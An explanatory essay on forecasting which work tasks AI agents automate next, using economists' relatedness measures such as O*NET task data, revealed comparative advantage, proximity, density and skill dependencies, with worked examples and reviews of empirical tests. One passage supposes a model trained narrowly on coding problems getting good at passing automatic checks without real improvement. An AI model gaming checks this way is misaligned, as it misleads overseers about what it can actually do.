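# Forecasting which tasks AI agents automate next from the relatedness of occupations

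## What is being forecast, and why relatedness might help

Economists have tried to forecast which parts of human work computers and robots will take over, and in what order. They now make similar forecasts for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, with little human direction between steps. Researchers in labor economics and economic geography predict what a worker, firm or region will do next from how closely a new activity is related to what it already does. For example, a cook is more likely to become a baker than a land surveyor. The same reasoning might help predict which tasks AI agents take on next.

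*Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 90% of the company's code. If we suppose that coding has been automated, the next task could be software testing, financial modeling or contract review. Most people would probably pick testing because it is close to coding. They may well be right, but that answer doesn't define what makes two tasks close for a machine or when a task counts as automated.

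### Occupations as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation mostly start from tasks rather than jobs. A task is a unit of work that an occupation requires, such as preparing a quarterly budget report, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, trace this approach to work by David Autor and others from 2003 onwards. The approach models the labor market as a collection of separate tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. Their examples are debugging code and cutting hair. This approach is useful because technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. It takes over some tasks, helps people with others, and sometimes creates new ones. Frank, Autor and colleagues (2019), in *Toward understanding the impact of artificial intelligence on labor*, similarly argue that a new technology changes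 the demand for particular skills, and that its effect on an occupation depends on which skills the occupation combines.

Forecasting at this level requires a list of tasks, and the usual one is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its entry for software developers has 17 tasks. Writing code is part of broader tasks, such as designing, developing and modifying software, rather than a task of its own. Much of the rest is conferring with engineers and customers, supervising programmers, training users and writing reports. So a company where AI writes 90% of the code has not automated 90% of what its developers do. The entry also includes developing or directing software tests, so testing, one of the candidates for "next", is already partly a developer's task.

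The current release contains 18,838 tasks, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. A task is "core" to its occupation if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale; otherwise it is "supplemental". Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, so the same work can appear as two separate tasks with nothing in the list connecting them. For example, O*NET's *Software Quality Assurance Analysts and Testers* and the developers' entry both include, in identical words, the task of storing, retrieving and manipulating data to analyze what a system can do and what it needs.

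O*NET connects tasks across occupations by grouping them into detailed work activities, such as "Develop testing routines or procedures." O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 of these activities, and its *Tasks to DWAs* lists 24,087 links between tasks and activities, an average of about 11.5 tasks per activity. The detailed activities are grouped into 332 intermediate activities, and those into 41 general ones, such as working with computers. A forecaster can use these levels to find related tasks. For the developers' testing task, O*NET returns the testers' tasks first, such as designing test plans and keeping automated test scripts current. Further down, it lists tasks done by security specialists who probe networks for weaknesses and by video game designers who plan how people will try out a game.

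Skills are a separate part of the database. Handa and colleagues count 35 of them, from critical thinking to equipment maintenance. Analysts rate how important each skill is to an occupation and what level of it the occupation needs. In an example from O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), eight analysts rate the importance of reading comprehension at 3.00 and negotiation at 2.00 for farm equipment mechanics. Because these ratings apply to whole occupations, O*NET has no figure for how much critical thinking goes into documenting a software defect compared with planning a test schedule. To compare two tasks by skill, an analyst has to assume that each task needs the skills of its whole occupation, or get the skills from another source.

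The skill categories are also coarse. Frank and colleagues found that "installation" is equally important to computer programmers and plumbers, who install different things. Some entries are older than others. According to O*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release brought new data from workers and occupational experts for 208 of the 912 occupations that have such data. A forecast based on O*NET therefore relies partly on descriptions of work from before AI agents did much of it.

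### Capability, use and displacement

A forecast that AI will automate a task could refer to at least three different events: AI becomes able to do the task, people start using AI for it, or people stop doing it for pay. Unless the forecast specifies which one, it can't be judged right or wrong.

Tests of AI models measure capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks provide a lot of information about what models can do, but not about how much the models speed up AI development in practice. For that, the company uses evidence from its own staff. Exposure scores, which estimate how far AI could in principle do or speed up a task, also measure capability. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that these scores leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how likely and how fast adoption is.

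Use often lags behind capability, since a firm has to buy a system, fit it into its routines and trust it. Use can also run ahead of capability, because people ask chatbots to do things that chatbots do badly. This is a good reason to measure success separately from use, as Anthropic does in its reports on how people use Claude. Use also doesn't imply that anyone lost work. Handa and colleagues note that many nutrition questions in chat records, which look like part of a dietitian's job, probably come from people who want advice about their own diet.

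The cash machine shows how far apart these events can be. Machines could hand out banknotes by the end of the 1960s. American banks installed them over the following decades, and Frank and colleagues recount that the number of bank tellers rose during that time. This may be partly because cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Tellers' work also shifted from clerical tasks towards selling and customer service. Someone who predicted in 1970 that machines would take over handing out cash would have been right about capability and eventually about use. If they had also predicted that the number of tellers would fall, they would have been wrong for many years. The events can also happen in a different order. An employer who expects AI to do a job next year may stop hiring for it now, so the human work shrinks before the capability exists.

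The similarity between two tasks may well help predict whether an AI system that can do one can do the other. It also helps somewhat in predicting use, because a firm that already uses AI to write code has the accounts, tools and habits to try it on tests. It is much less useful for predicting displacement. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that the effect on jobs depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall, and on what new tasks appear. For example, nobody could have predicted the demand for bank branches from how similar counting cash is to some other task.

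Use can be either automation or augmentation. Automation means that AI completes a task without a person doing or correcting it. Augmentation means that a person does the task with AI help, or checks and edits what AI produced. The 90% figure for Anthropic's code measures who wrote the code, not who checked it, so it doesn't show which is happening. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported a finer breakdown for the company's model research and development. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, which Anthropic defines as being able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. It "collaborated" on about 90%, doing large chunks under close human direction. The collaboration is augmentation, and even the 26% isn't strictly automation if the supervisors correct Claude's output. A researcher who recorded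 coding as automated that month would therefore have overstated the extent of automation.

### The relatedness hypothesis and its rival

Two activities are related to the extent that they draw on the same skills or other capabilities, so that being able to do one makes the other easier to enter. This idea is useful in career advice. For example, Frank and colleagues ask which other jobs might suit paralegals if demand for their work fell. They connect occupations that need similar skills, reasoning that workers can probably move between them more easily.

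Applying this to AI means treating AI as the worker who moves. The AI task set, A(t), contains the tasks that AI performs, or that people use it for, at time t. Membership needs a stated threshold, since one lawyer pasting one contract into a chatbot shouldn't put contract review in the set. The relatedness hypothesis is that tasks outside the set are more likely to join it in the next period if they are more closely related to its members. Formally, P(i ∈ A(t+1) | i ∉ A(t)) rises with the relatedness of task i to A(t). Researchers compute that relatedness from the proximity of pairs of activities and usually express it as a density.

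A rough forecast based on relatedness to software development puts testing first, then financial modeling, then contract review. Testing shares a detailed work activity with software development, and even a task with identical wording. Financial modeling shares some mathematics and perhaps some programming. Contract review shares reading comprehension and critical thinking, which O*NET counts among developers' essential skills, but so many office jobs need both that sharing them is weak evidence.

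That prediction needs two assumptions. The first is that an AI system's ability on a task carries over to other tasks that need the same skills. This is easy to believe of writing code and writing tests, since both require working out what a program does and where it might fail. But it might not hold if a company trains a model so narrowly on coding problems with automatic checks that the model gets good at passing those checks and not much better at software in general.

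The other assumption, that relatedness among human jobs measures this carry-over for machines, is more doubtful. Two jobs may be close for people only because people share abilities that no list of job skills needs to mention. A programmer who moves into testing can remember last week's meeting and notice that a colleague looks worried about a release. If AI lacks an ability of that kind, and only one of the two jobs depends on it, the jobs are further apart for AI than the human data suggest. Jobs can also be closer for AI than for people. Frank and colleagues give the example of civil engineers and doctors, who both need long education but whose skills are largely nontransferable. The distance could be much shorter for a model trained on the textbooks of both professions. Some measures of relatedness also include information, such as job titles, that has no clear bearing on whether AI can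 do a job. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* names three ingredients of the similarity behind O*NET's lists of related occupations: what people in the occupations do, what they know, and what the occupations are called.

A rival hypothesis is that AI improves at nearly every task at once. When a new general-purpose model is released, it is immediately better at code, contracts and spreadsheets, rather than its ability spreading from one task to neighboring ones. In the simplest version, AI has a single general level of ability, every task has a difficulty, and a task joins the AI task set when the level passes the difficulty. Tasks would still join in some order, but difficulty would set that order, so knowing how hard contract review is would be more useful than knowing how much it resembles coding.

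The two hypotheses can produce much the same data. Related tasks are often about equally hard, so under the rival hypothesis AI would automate them at about the same time, and relatedness would look like a good predictor even if no ability had carried over from one task to another. To tell the hypotheses apart, a researcher would have to compare tasks of equal difficulty, some close to what AI already does and some far from it. If AI automates the close ones first, relatedness improves the forecast; otherwise, a measure of difficulty would be enough. Both hypotheses could also be partly true, with AI improving broadly but gaining somewhat more on tasks near those where it is already strong. The practical question would then be how large that extra gain is.

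### What early warning would require

If the relatedness hypothesis holds and the predicted order of the three candidates is right, the order would be useful to someone choosing between a career in testing and one in contract law. It would not be enough for a government that wants warning of a large economic change, because it doesn't include dates. Contract review might follow testing by six months or six years, and the relatedness scores would be the same.

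Timing has to come from something else, most simply from extending the rate at which tasks have joined the AI task set so far. This works only while the rate holds, so it fails in a capability jump, which is a rise in what AI can do, within a short period, that is much larger than the previous trend implied. Warning would matter most in that case, yet a forecast could have every task in the right order and still put the dates years too late.

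The warning also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Handa and colleagues hope that tracking AI use will give policymakers time to respond. Their lead time depends partly on which event they watch. If firms adopt AI as slowly as banks installed cash machines, a signal about capability will come well before any job losses, but it will be a poor guide to which jobs will go, or when. If adoption is quick, there will be little time to respond. Huamani reported that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from none in February 2026 to about a quarter in August. To be ready by August, a response that took a year to prepare would have had to begin while that share was still zero.

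## How relatedness is measured and turned into a forecast

A quick look at what each task shares with software development was enough to rank testing ahead of financial modeling and contract review. To calculate such a ranking, a forecaster needs a number for how related each pair of activities is and a rule that combines those numbers into one score per candidate. *Evaluating the principle of relatedness* (Li and Neffke, 2022) describes the usual procedure for places. Researchers measure how strongly each activity is present in a place, then how related each pair of activities is, and finally how much activity related to a given candidate is present there. Each step involves choices, and Li and Neffke tested tens of thousands of combinations.

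The most common formulas come from research on international trade, where they are also easiest to follow.

### From exports to a forecast

In *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007) asked how countries come to export new products. They assumed that making a product takes capabilities that suit some products and not others. An oil pipeline can't carry fresh fruit, but a cold store for one kind of fruit can also hold other fresh produce. Nobody has a full list of these capabilities, so they inferred how related two products are from what countries export. If two products need similar capabilities, the same countries should tend to export both.

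They first had to decide when a country counts as an exporter of a product, since many countries export a little of a great many things. They used revealed comparative advantage (RCA):

RCA = (activity's share in the unit) ÷ (activity's share across all units)

If coffee makes up 10% of a country's exports and 0.5% of world exports, the country's RCA in coffee is 20. A country counts as present in a product if its RCA in that product is above 1. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (Wachs, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ratio to cities and programming skills, which it infers from the questions that developers answer on the website Stack Overflow. If a city's developers spend 3% of their time on a skill and developers worldwide spend 2% of theirs on it, the city's RCA in that skill is 1.5.

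RCA measures specialization rather than ability. A large, varied city may have thousands of good game programmers and still have an RCA below 1 in game programming. And because shares add up to 100%, no unit can have an RCA above 1 in everything. If AI got better at every task, and people's use of it for each task grew by the same proportion, its RCAs wouldn't change. A researcher would need an absolute threshold to record that kind of improvement.

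Once presence is settled, the proximity of two activities follows from how often the same units have both:

φ(i,j) = min{ P(i given j), P(j given i) }

Here P(i given j) is the share of units with activity j that also have activity i. *Shooting High or Low* (2018) writes the same proximity as the number of countries with both products divided by the number with the more common one. So if the proximity is 0.4, a country with either product has at least a 40% chance of having the other.

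Taking the smaller probability removes false links that arise with rare products. Suppose only one country exports a certain mineral, and it also exports wine. Then P(wine given mineral) is 1, although the two products are unrelated. P(mineral given wine) is tiny because many countries export wine, so the pair gets a low proximity. This makes proximity a strict measure, and 65% of the proximities among the 775 products that Hidalgo and colleagues compared were below 0.2.

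The last step combines the proximities into a density for each candidate:

density(i) = (sum of φ(i,j) over the activities j already present) ÷ (sum of φ(i,j) over all other activities j)

A density of 0.4 means activities already present account for 40% of the candidate's total proximity. The forecast is that absent activities with a high density will enter before those with a low density.

To check such a forecast, researchers also need a definition of entry. Hidalgo and colleagues counted a product as new if a country's RCA in it was below 0.5 in 1990 and above 1 in 1995, and excluded products that ended up in between. Wachs and colleagues require a larger increase, from 0.25 or less to at least 1. Without a gap between the two thresholds, a small change in RCA, such as from 0.98 to 1.02, would count as a new activity.

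### A worked example with four tasks

For tasks, the obvious unit is the occupation. Suppose there are five occupations and four tasks, spread like this:

| Task | Occupation 1 | Occupation 2 | Occupation 3 | Occupation 4 | Occupation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | yes | | | |
| C | | | yes | yes | yes |
| D | | | | yes | yes |

Both occupations that include B also include A, so P(A given B) is 1. Only two of the three occupations that include A also include B, so P(B given A) is 0.67. Proximity is the smaller of these two numbers, so A and B have a proximity of 0.67. A and C each appear in three occupations but share only occupation 3, so their proximity is 0.33. C and D have a proximity of 0.67, by the same calculation as for A and B. The remaining pairs never occur together and have a proximity of 0.

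Now suppose that only A is present, for instance because it is the only one of the four that AI performs. The densities of the others are:

- B: 0.67 ÷ 0.67 = 1.0
- C: 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.67) = 0.33
- D: 0 ÷ 0.67 = 0

The forecast order is therefore B, C, D. B's entry does not change the density of C or D, because B has no proximity to either. C's entry raises the density of D from the lowest possible value to the highest, 0.67 ÷ 0.67 = 1.0. A forecaster who calculated the densities only once would have had the order right in this case, but would not have known that a single entry could move D to the top of the list.

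In this example, B has a density of 1.0 because A is the only task it is related to. B's density would still be 1.0 if their proximity were only 0.05, since 0.05 ÷ 0.05 is also 1. The formula that Hidalgo and colleagues give is a share of the candidate's links, however strong or weak those links are. Yet both Hidalgo and colleagues and *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) describe density in words as an average of proximity or relatedness, which suggests that weak links would produce a low score. The difference probably matters little with 775 products, most of which have links to many others, but in a short list of tasks, a candidate with one weak link could come first. One safeguard is to check the candidate's proximity to its nearest present neighbor as well, which Hidalgo and colleagues did separately.

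Real task lists cause a worse problem because O*NET ties each task to a single occupation. Any two tasks in the same occupation would have a proximity of 1, and any two in different occupations a proximity of 0, so the calculation would only reproduce O*NET's grouping of tasks by occupation. Researchers therefore have to either apply co-occurrence to O*NET's work activities or skills, which many occupations share, or measure closeness in some other way.

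### Other measures of closeness

One alternative is to watch where people go when they change jobs. Neffke and Henning (2013), in *Skill relatedness and firm diversification*, proposed this for industries, reasoning that people who switch will probably stay in industries that value the skills from their previous work. Raw counts of switches would mislead, because two large industries exchange many workers even if they have little in common. Neffke, Otto and Weyh (2017), in *Inter-industry labor flows*, therefore divide the observed number of moves by the number to expect from chance:

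R(i,j) = (moves from i to j × all moves) ÷ (all moves out of i × all moves into j)

If 1,000 people leave industry i, and industry j takes in 2% of everyone who switches, we would expect 20 to move from i to j by chance. If 60 do, R, the ratio of actual to expected moves, is 3. Neffke and colleagues rescale R as (R − 1) ÷ (R + 1), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when actual and expected moves are equal. An R of 3 becomes 0.5.

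Neffke and colleagues applied this to German social security records from 1999 to 2008, which cover about 20 million workers a year. Job moves were very concentrated, with 3.3% of the possible pairs of industries accounting for 80% of switches. In 56% of pairs, nobody switched in nine years. Some of those pairs are surely unrelated, but others may just be small industries that never happened to exchange workers. Because a merger or a change of identification number can look like many people changing jobs, they also removed about 531,000 of 1.8 million apparent switches a year.

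The great strength of this measure is that it is based on job moves people actually made. Its main weakness for forecasting tasks is that people move between whole jobs, so if many bookkeepers become payroll clerks, the records don't show which of their tasks made the move possible.

Mealy, del Rio-Chanona and Farmer, in *What you do at work matters*, get closer to the work itself. They compare occupations by O*NET's intermediate work activities, and they give scarce activities more weight. Two occupations that both research healthcare issues have more in common than two that both direct organizational operations, which a great many occupations do. Each shared activity counts for 1 divided by the number of occupations that have it. If S is the sum of these weights, and n is the number of activities in an occupation, the similarity is:

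γ(i,j) = min{ S ÷ n(i), S ÷ n(j) }

For example, suppose one occupation has ten activities, another has five, and they share two. Fifty occupations have one of the shared activities, and only two have the other. Then S is 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52, with nearly all of it coming from the rarer activity, and γ is 0.52 ÷ 10 = 0.052.

Mealy and colleagues use γ to draw a network of occupations, the Job Space, in which they find nine clusters. They then swap occupations and activities in the formula to get the Work Activity Space, where two activities are close if the same occupations tend to include both. It has eleven clusters, including healthcare and computer systems. The Work Activity Space is more useful for forecasting automation because it connects activities rather than occupations. But it also treats each activity as either part of an occupation or not, so something a worker does once a year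 counts as much as something she does all day. Using more detailed activities doesn't necessarily help. The intermediate activities explained about 9% of the variation in people's job moves, while O*NET's more detailed activities explained at most 3.8%.

The same approach works for skills. Ahmad Alabdulkareem and colleagues used it in a 2018 paper, which MIT Media Lab's *Skillscape* summarizes as a new framework for "skill complementarity". Dawson, Williams and Rizoiu (2020), in *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways*, set out the formula and apply it to about 8 million Australian job advertisements. A skill counts for an advertisement if its RCA there is at least 1, so a skill that nearly every employer asks for counts only where the advertisement lists few others. The similarity θ of two skills is then the proximity formula again, with advertisements in place of countries.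 To compare two occupations, Dawson and colleagues pair every skill in one with every skill in the other and take a weighted average:

Θ = (sum of w₁ × w₂ × θ over all pairs) ÷ (sum of w₁ × w₂ over all pairs)

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how important each skill is to its own occupation. Even an occupation's similarity to itself is usually less than 1, because most of its skills aren't perfectly similar to one another.

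Job advertisements are much more up to date than O*NET. TensorFlow, a software tool for building AI models, appeared as a skill in November 2015, and Dawson and colleagues' method could detect it in 2016. But advertisements list what employers think to ask for, so an advertisement for an accountant may omit basic skills such as arithmetic and may well include general traits such as enthusiasm.

Another way to compare occupations is by their mix of tasks. Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg did this in a 2010 paper, which Wachs and colleagues list among studies that use detailed information on workers' skills and tasks. Each occupation becomes a row of numbers, q, one for how common each task is in it, and the distance between two occupations depends on the angle between their rows:

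distance = 1 − (sum of q₁ × q₂) ÷ √(sum of q₁² × sum of q₂²)

With only two tasks, occupations with the profiles (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a distance of 1 − 6 ÷ 10 = 0.4. The profiles (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a distance of 0 because the formula compares the mix of tasks and ignores the amounts. This can make a junior bookkeeper and a finance director look closer than they are. The formula also treats all tasks as equally different. If writing code and testing code are separate entries, an occupation that only writes code is as far from one that only tests code as it is from one that only bathes patients.

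Text embeddings avoid that problem. A language model converts each task description into a long row of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar rows. The forecaster then compares two rows by the same angle calculation:

similarity = (sum of a × b) ÷ √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

This method needs only a description, so it works for individual O*NET tasks, including tasks that nobody does yet. However, it measures only how similar two descriptions are. "Negotiate a commercial lease" and "file a commercial lease" are close in wording and subject, but someone who can file a lease may be bad at negotiating one. The calculation uses no evidence about what workers or employers do, except what the model learned from its training text.

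### Why the measures disagree

These measures would give similar answers if shared skills were the only reason for two activities to go together. There are several others.

Skills can occur together without being similar, most importantly because employers want both from the same person. Wachs and colleagues point out that skills can be related because they are similar or because people have to combine them to get a useful result, and that both kinds of related skills show up in the same workers. Dawson and colleagues likewise warn that their θ measures whether two skills complement each other, not whether one could replace the other. For example, a delivery driver drives and carries parcels up the stairs. These tasks occur together in many jobs, but being good at one is little help with the other, for a person or a machine.

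Pay also affects job moves. People seldom volunteer for a large pay cut, so moves tend to connect occupations with similar wages, whatever the work is. Neffke and Henning allowed for this by including wage levels, along with the size and growth of each industry, when they calculated how many moves to expect. People also choose jobs that fit their values, or hear about them from friends. Neffke and Henning answered that an applicant still needs the skills to get hired, and that the friends who help are often former colleagues or classmates with similar skills. They also found that their index correlated strongly with a survey of the skills that workers use. This is a fairly good case for treating job moves as mostly a matter of skill, but it doesn't show how much other factors contribute.

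Licensing can make measures of relatedness understate or overstate how much skill two occupations or tasks share. A nurse with twenty years on a ward may know much of what a junior doctor knows, but very few nurses become doctors, because they would need a medical degree first. A measure based on job moves would therefore understate how similar the two occupations' skills are. A measure based on which tasks occur together can have the opposite error. Many places reserve both diagnosing illness and signing death certificates for doctors, so the two tasks occur together because of the law, even though filling in a certificate takes very little of the skill a diagnosis requires.

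Geography is another source of false links. Li and Neffke note that ski resorts and hydroelectric plants often occupy the same regions, but no firm specializes in both. They found that sharing workers explains a lot about which industries occur together within a single workplace or firm, and much less about which occur together in a city or country. They also found that relatedness predicted the location of mines, public services and other industries that don't choose a place mainly for its local capabilities. So a measure that predicts well may not be measuring shared capabilities.

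Of these reasons, only shared skill gives much ground for expecting AI's ability to carry over from one occupation to another. A wage gap or a missing license can keep people from changing jobs, but it doesn't affect whether a model can do the work. Employer demand may still help predict where firms use AI.

Li and Neffke tested whether their relatedness measures contained any useful information by comparing them with versions that used random relatedness numbers. About 10% to 20% of the real measures did no better than the random ones. Anyone who builds a relatedness forecast for AI could run the same test in an afternoon.

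### When one skill presupposes another

Proximity has the same value in both directions, even though moving from one job to another is often easier than moving back. *Some New Views on Product Space and Related Diversification* (2022) notes that the proximity formula turns asymmetric information into a symmetric number. *Automation Will Set Occupational Mobility Free* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2024) gives an example in which one occupation requires five skills and another requires only three of those five. Someone in the three-skill occupation has 60% of the skills the other job needs, while someone in the five-skill occupation has all the skills the smaller job needs. Lee and colleagues keep the two figures, 0.6 and 1, as separate measures, whereas the proximity formula would give 0.6 for both moves.

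Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues (2025), in *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital*, use the asymmetry to work out which skills build on which. According to a preprint of the paper, *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2023), they start with 120 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge from O*NET and mark each as needed or not needed in each occupation. They keep the pairs that occur together more often than they would by chance, then compare the probability that an occupation needs each one given that it needs the other. Occupations that need programming are very likely to need mathematics, but most occupations that need mathematics don't need programming, so they draw an arrow from mathematics to programming. In the same way, negotiation depends on oral expression, and mathematics depends on deductive reasoning.

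Some specialized skills have few such foundations. Repairing, for example, mostly occurs with other specialized skills and doesn't rest much on general ones.

Every arrow runs from a more common skill to a rarer one. Both conditional probabilities have the same numerator, the number of occupations that need both skills, so the larger one is always the probability that an occupation needs the more common skill given that it needs the rarer one. The direction of an arrow therefore shows only which skill is more common, and the real finding is which pairs of skills have an arrow. An arrow also doesn't prove that people learn the skills in that order. Hosseinioun and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from how organizations add requirements as jobs become more senior, because O*NET records what jobs require and not how people learned to do them.

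In the four-task example, dependencies and density give nearly the same ranking. B never occurs without A, and D never occurs without C, so the arrows run from A to B and from C to D. When A is present, B's prerequisite is met but D's isn't. The only difference is that density ranks B ahead of C, while dependencies don't, because C has no prerequisite.

The two approaches come apart when a common skill is missing. Imagine 100 occupations, of which ten need mathematics. Among those ten, software developers need programming, physics teachers need physics, and physicists need both; the other seven need neither. The proximity of programming and physics is 0.5, because each occurs in two occupations and they share one. The proximity of mathematics to either is only 0.2, because just two of its ten occupations need the other skill. If programming is the only one of the three that is present, the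 densities are:

- Physics: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71
- Mathematics: 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5

So density puts physics before mathematics, even though physics depends on mathematics (every occupation that needs physics also needs mathematics). Density reverses the order because the proximity formula penalizes common skills, and skills that others depend on are nearly always common.

This situation is less artificial for an AI system, whose developers can train it directly on specialized work, than for people, who rarely learn to program without learning some mathematics on the way. But an AI system may also not need to learn prerequisites in the order people do, and data on occupations can't show whether it does.

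Hosseinioun and colleagues built their network to study careers and wages, so using it to forecast entry requires adding a rule for missing prerequisites. A strict rule would exclude a candidate until all its prerequisites were present, and a looser one would lower its score for each one missing. Their findings about careers favor the looser rule. In résumés covering 70 million job changes, people moved into jobs that demanded more general and more specialized skills, rather than finishing the general ones first. A person's mathematics, for example, might still be improving long after she had started to program.

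## How well relatedness has predicted moves by workers, firms and regions

Researchers have tested density and similar scores on exports, jobs, industries and programming skills. In nearly all of these tests, workers, firms and places take up related activities more often than unrelated ones. It is far less clear how much relatedness improves a forecast, because simple rules that ignore it also predict a good deal.

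### Countries and new exports

Hidalgo and colleagues followed countries' exports from 1990 to 1995. For 79% of products, the countries that entered had started with a higher average density than the countries that didn't. If density were irrelevant, we would expect this for roughly half of products.

A country's chance of entering a new product within five years also rose with the product's proximity to the nearest one the country already exported. The chance was almost zero at a proximity of 0.1 and about 15% at 0.8. Low proximity was therefore a good reason to rule a product out, but entry within five years was still unlikely even when proximity was very high.

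Hidalgo and colleagues built their product map from exports in 1998–2000, which weakens this test. If they used the same proximities to study moves between 1990 and 1995, the map already reflected some of the moves it was supposed to predict.

A forecast over many steps also depends heavily on how large a jump it allows. Hidalgo and colleagues simulated countries moving repeatedly to any product above a minimum proximity to something they already made. With a minimum of 0.55, most countries eventually reached the most sophisticated products. With 0.65, Chile couldn't move to any new product, and the gap between rich and poor countries stayed about the same.

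### Workers and firms

Dawson and colleagues tested their measure of skill similarity on 2,999 job changes from an Australian household survey from 2012 to 2018. They paired each real change with a fake one from the same starting occupation to a random destination. They then trained a model on 80% of the data to tell real changes from fake ones, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right half the time. The model was right 73% of the time with skill distance alone, 74% without it but with other information such as pay, required education and the number of people in each occupation, and 76% with both.

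These figures are less impressive than they look, because a third of the real job changes were within the same occupation, while the fake ones, which had random destinations, hardly ever were. A rule that classified a move as real only when the two occupations matched would be right about a third of the real moves and nearly all the fake ones. Its accuracy would be about 67%, only six points below that of the model that used skill distance.

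When Dawson and colleagues dropped moves within the same occupation, the gap in skill distance between real and random moves shrank from 0.42 to 0.14 standard deviations. The gap was statistically significant in 87 of 100 repeats of this test, each with a new set of random destinations. People seem to prefer occupations that need similar skills, but by this measure the preference is weak.

Shared skills seem to matter more for firms. Neffke and Henning measured skill relatedness because they expected a firm to find it easier to enter an industry where its staff's skills are useful. Li and Neffke looked at which industries US firms combine, and measured how similar those industries are in the occupations they employ. When this similarity was one standard deviation higher, two industries occurred together more than twice as often in the same firm, and more than seven times as often in the same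 workplace. Supply links, where one industry buys from the other, made a difference of about 4% to 6% within firms and workplaces. However, these figures describe businesses that firms run side by side and don't show which came first, so they are only indirect evidence about how firms diversify.

Relatedness measured on one kind of unit also doesn't always predict what another kind will do. *Machine learning to assess relatedness* (2022) reports that a model built on countries' exports was useless for predicting what firms would export, although a model built on firms could predict countries' exports. Relatedness measured among human occupations may likewise not carry over to AI, which is a much bigger change of unit.

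### Cities and programming skills

Wachs and colleagues ran a larger and more recent test, on 237 programming skills in 903 cities. They treated two skills as related if the same people tended to answer questions about both on Stack Overflow. A city counted as entering a skill if its RCA rose from below 0.25 in 2008–2018 to above 1 in 2019–2023. About 131,000 city-skill pairs started below 0.25, and 15.6% of them became entries. The density scores were based on each city's skills in 2018, just before the entry period.

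With density as the only predictor, an increase of one standard deviation (0.10) went with a 6.8 percentage point higher chance of entry. Wachs and colleagues then controlled for how many users the city already had in the skill. They also added fixed effects, which give every city and every skill its own baseline, so that a city that enters many skills, or a skill that many cities enter, doesn't count as evidence for relatedness. The effect fell to 5.0 points, enough to raise an average chance of entry from about one in six to one in five. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of density raised the chance by about 12 points.

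The effect survives the controls fairly well, but most of the variation in entry remains unexplained. Density alone accounted for 3.4% of it, and the fullest model for 8.3%. Wachs and colleagues give no figure for the controls without density, so density's share of the 8.3% is unclear. Low figures are normal for a yes-or-no outcome. Some entries may also be noise, because a few active users could push a small city's RCA past both thresholds.

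They also studied how fast cities took up 35 skills that were new in this period, such as deep learning and blockchain. They scored each model by how often it ordered two cases of adoption correctly; guessing would score 50%. A model using only each city's distance from where the skill originated scored 53%. A model using only density, or how related the skill was to what the city's developers already knew, scored 69%. Adding distance, population and the diversity of the city's skills raised this to 71%.

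Some of density's apparent effect on speed was an effect of diversity. A rise of one standard deviation in density went with a 74% higher rate of adoption before controlling for population and diversity, and a 34% higher rate after. A city with a broad range of skills has a fairly high density around almost everything and also tends to adopt almost everything sooner.

The relationship between density and time to adoption was about 37% less steep for the new skills than for established ones. With only 35 new skills, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.055). If the difference is real, density is less useful for forecasting new activities, which are often the ones people most want to predict.

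### Why related activities should grow together

Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, derive the effect of relatedness from assumptions about production and investment. In their model, an economy c has each capability b to some degree r(c,b), and an activity p requires it to some degree q(p,b). Both numbers run from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, output is:

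Y(c,p) = product over all b of [1 − q(p,b) × (1 − r(c,b))]

Because the formula multiplies the terms for each capability, one weak capability can keep the whole activity's output low. Suppose an activity fully requires two capabilities, and the economy has one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Output is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the activity didn't need the second capability at all, output would be 0.9.

Producing something also builds up the capabilities that it uses:

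rate of change of r(c,b) = γ × (1 − r(c,b))^β × sum over activities p′ of [Y(c,p′) × Q(p′,b)]

Here γ is the share of output that goes into investment, and Q(p′,b) is the share of activity p′'s requirements that capability b makes up. The factor in the middle slows growth as the capability approaches its maximum, and β sets how strongly. Combining the two equations gives the growth of any activity:

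growth rate of Y(c,p) = sum over activities p′ of [Y(c,p′) × K(c,p,p′)]

K is positive if p and p′ share a capability that still has room to grow. Like density, the formula therefore adds up what the economy already does and gives more weight to activities that have more in common with the candidate. For example, a country that makes radar equipment reinvests some of the proceeds in making more of it, so it ends up with more electronics engineers. They help it make radios too, but would help it make cheese only if cheese needed some of the same capabilities.

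Predicting a country's future products from its current ones depends mainly on assuming that activities share capabilities and that the money an activity earns goes back into that activity. Hidalgo and Stojkoski justify the second assumption by supposing that entrepreneurs waste much of what they invest in sectors they don't understand, so they stay with what they know. If entrepreneurs could invest equally well anywhere, a country's current products would predict its future ones less accurately.

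The result holds for any production function in which more of a capability raises output or leaves it unchanged, so the function doesn't have to multiply the capabilities together, and the capabilities don't have to complement each other. The function's exact form matters only for more detailed predictions, such as that density has less effect in economies that already have most capabilities. Because the result concerns growth, it explains entry into an activity only when growth raises the activity above the RCA threshold.

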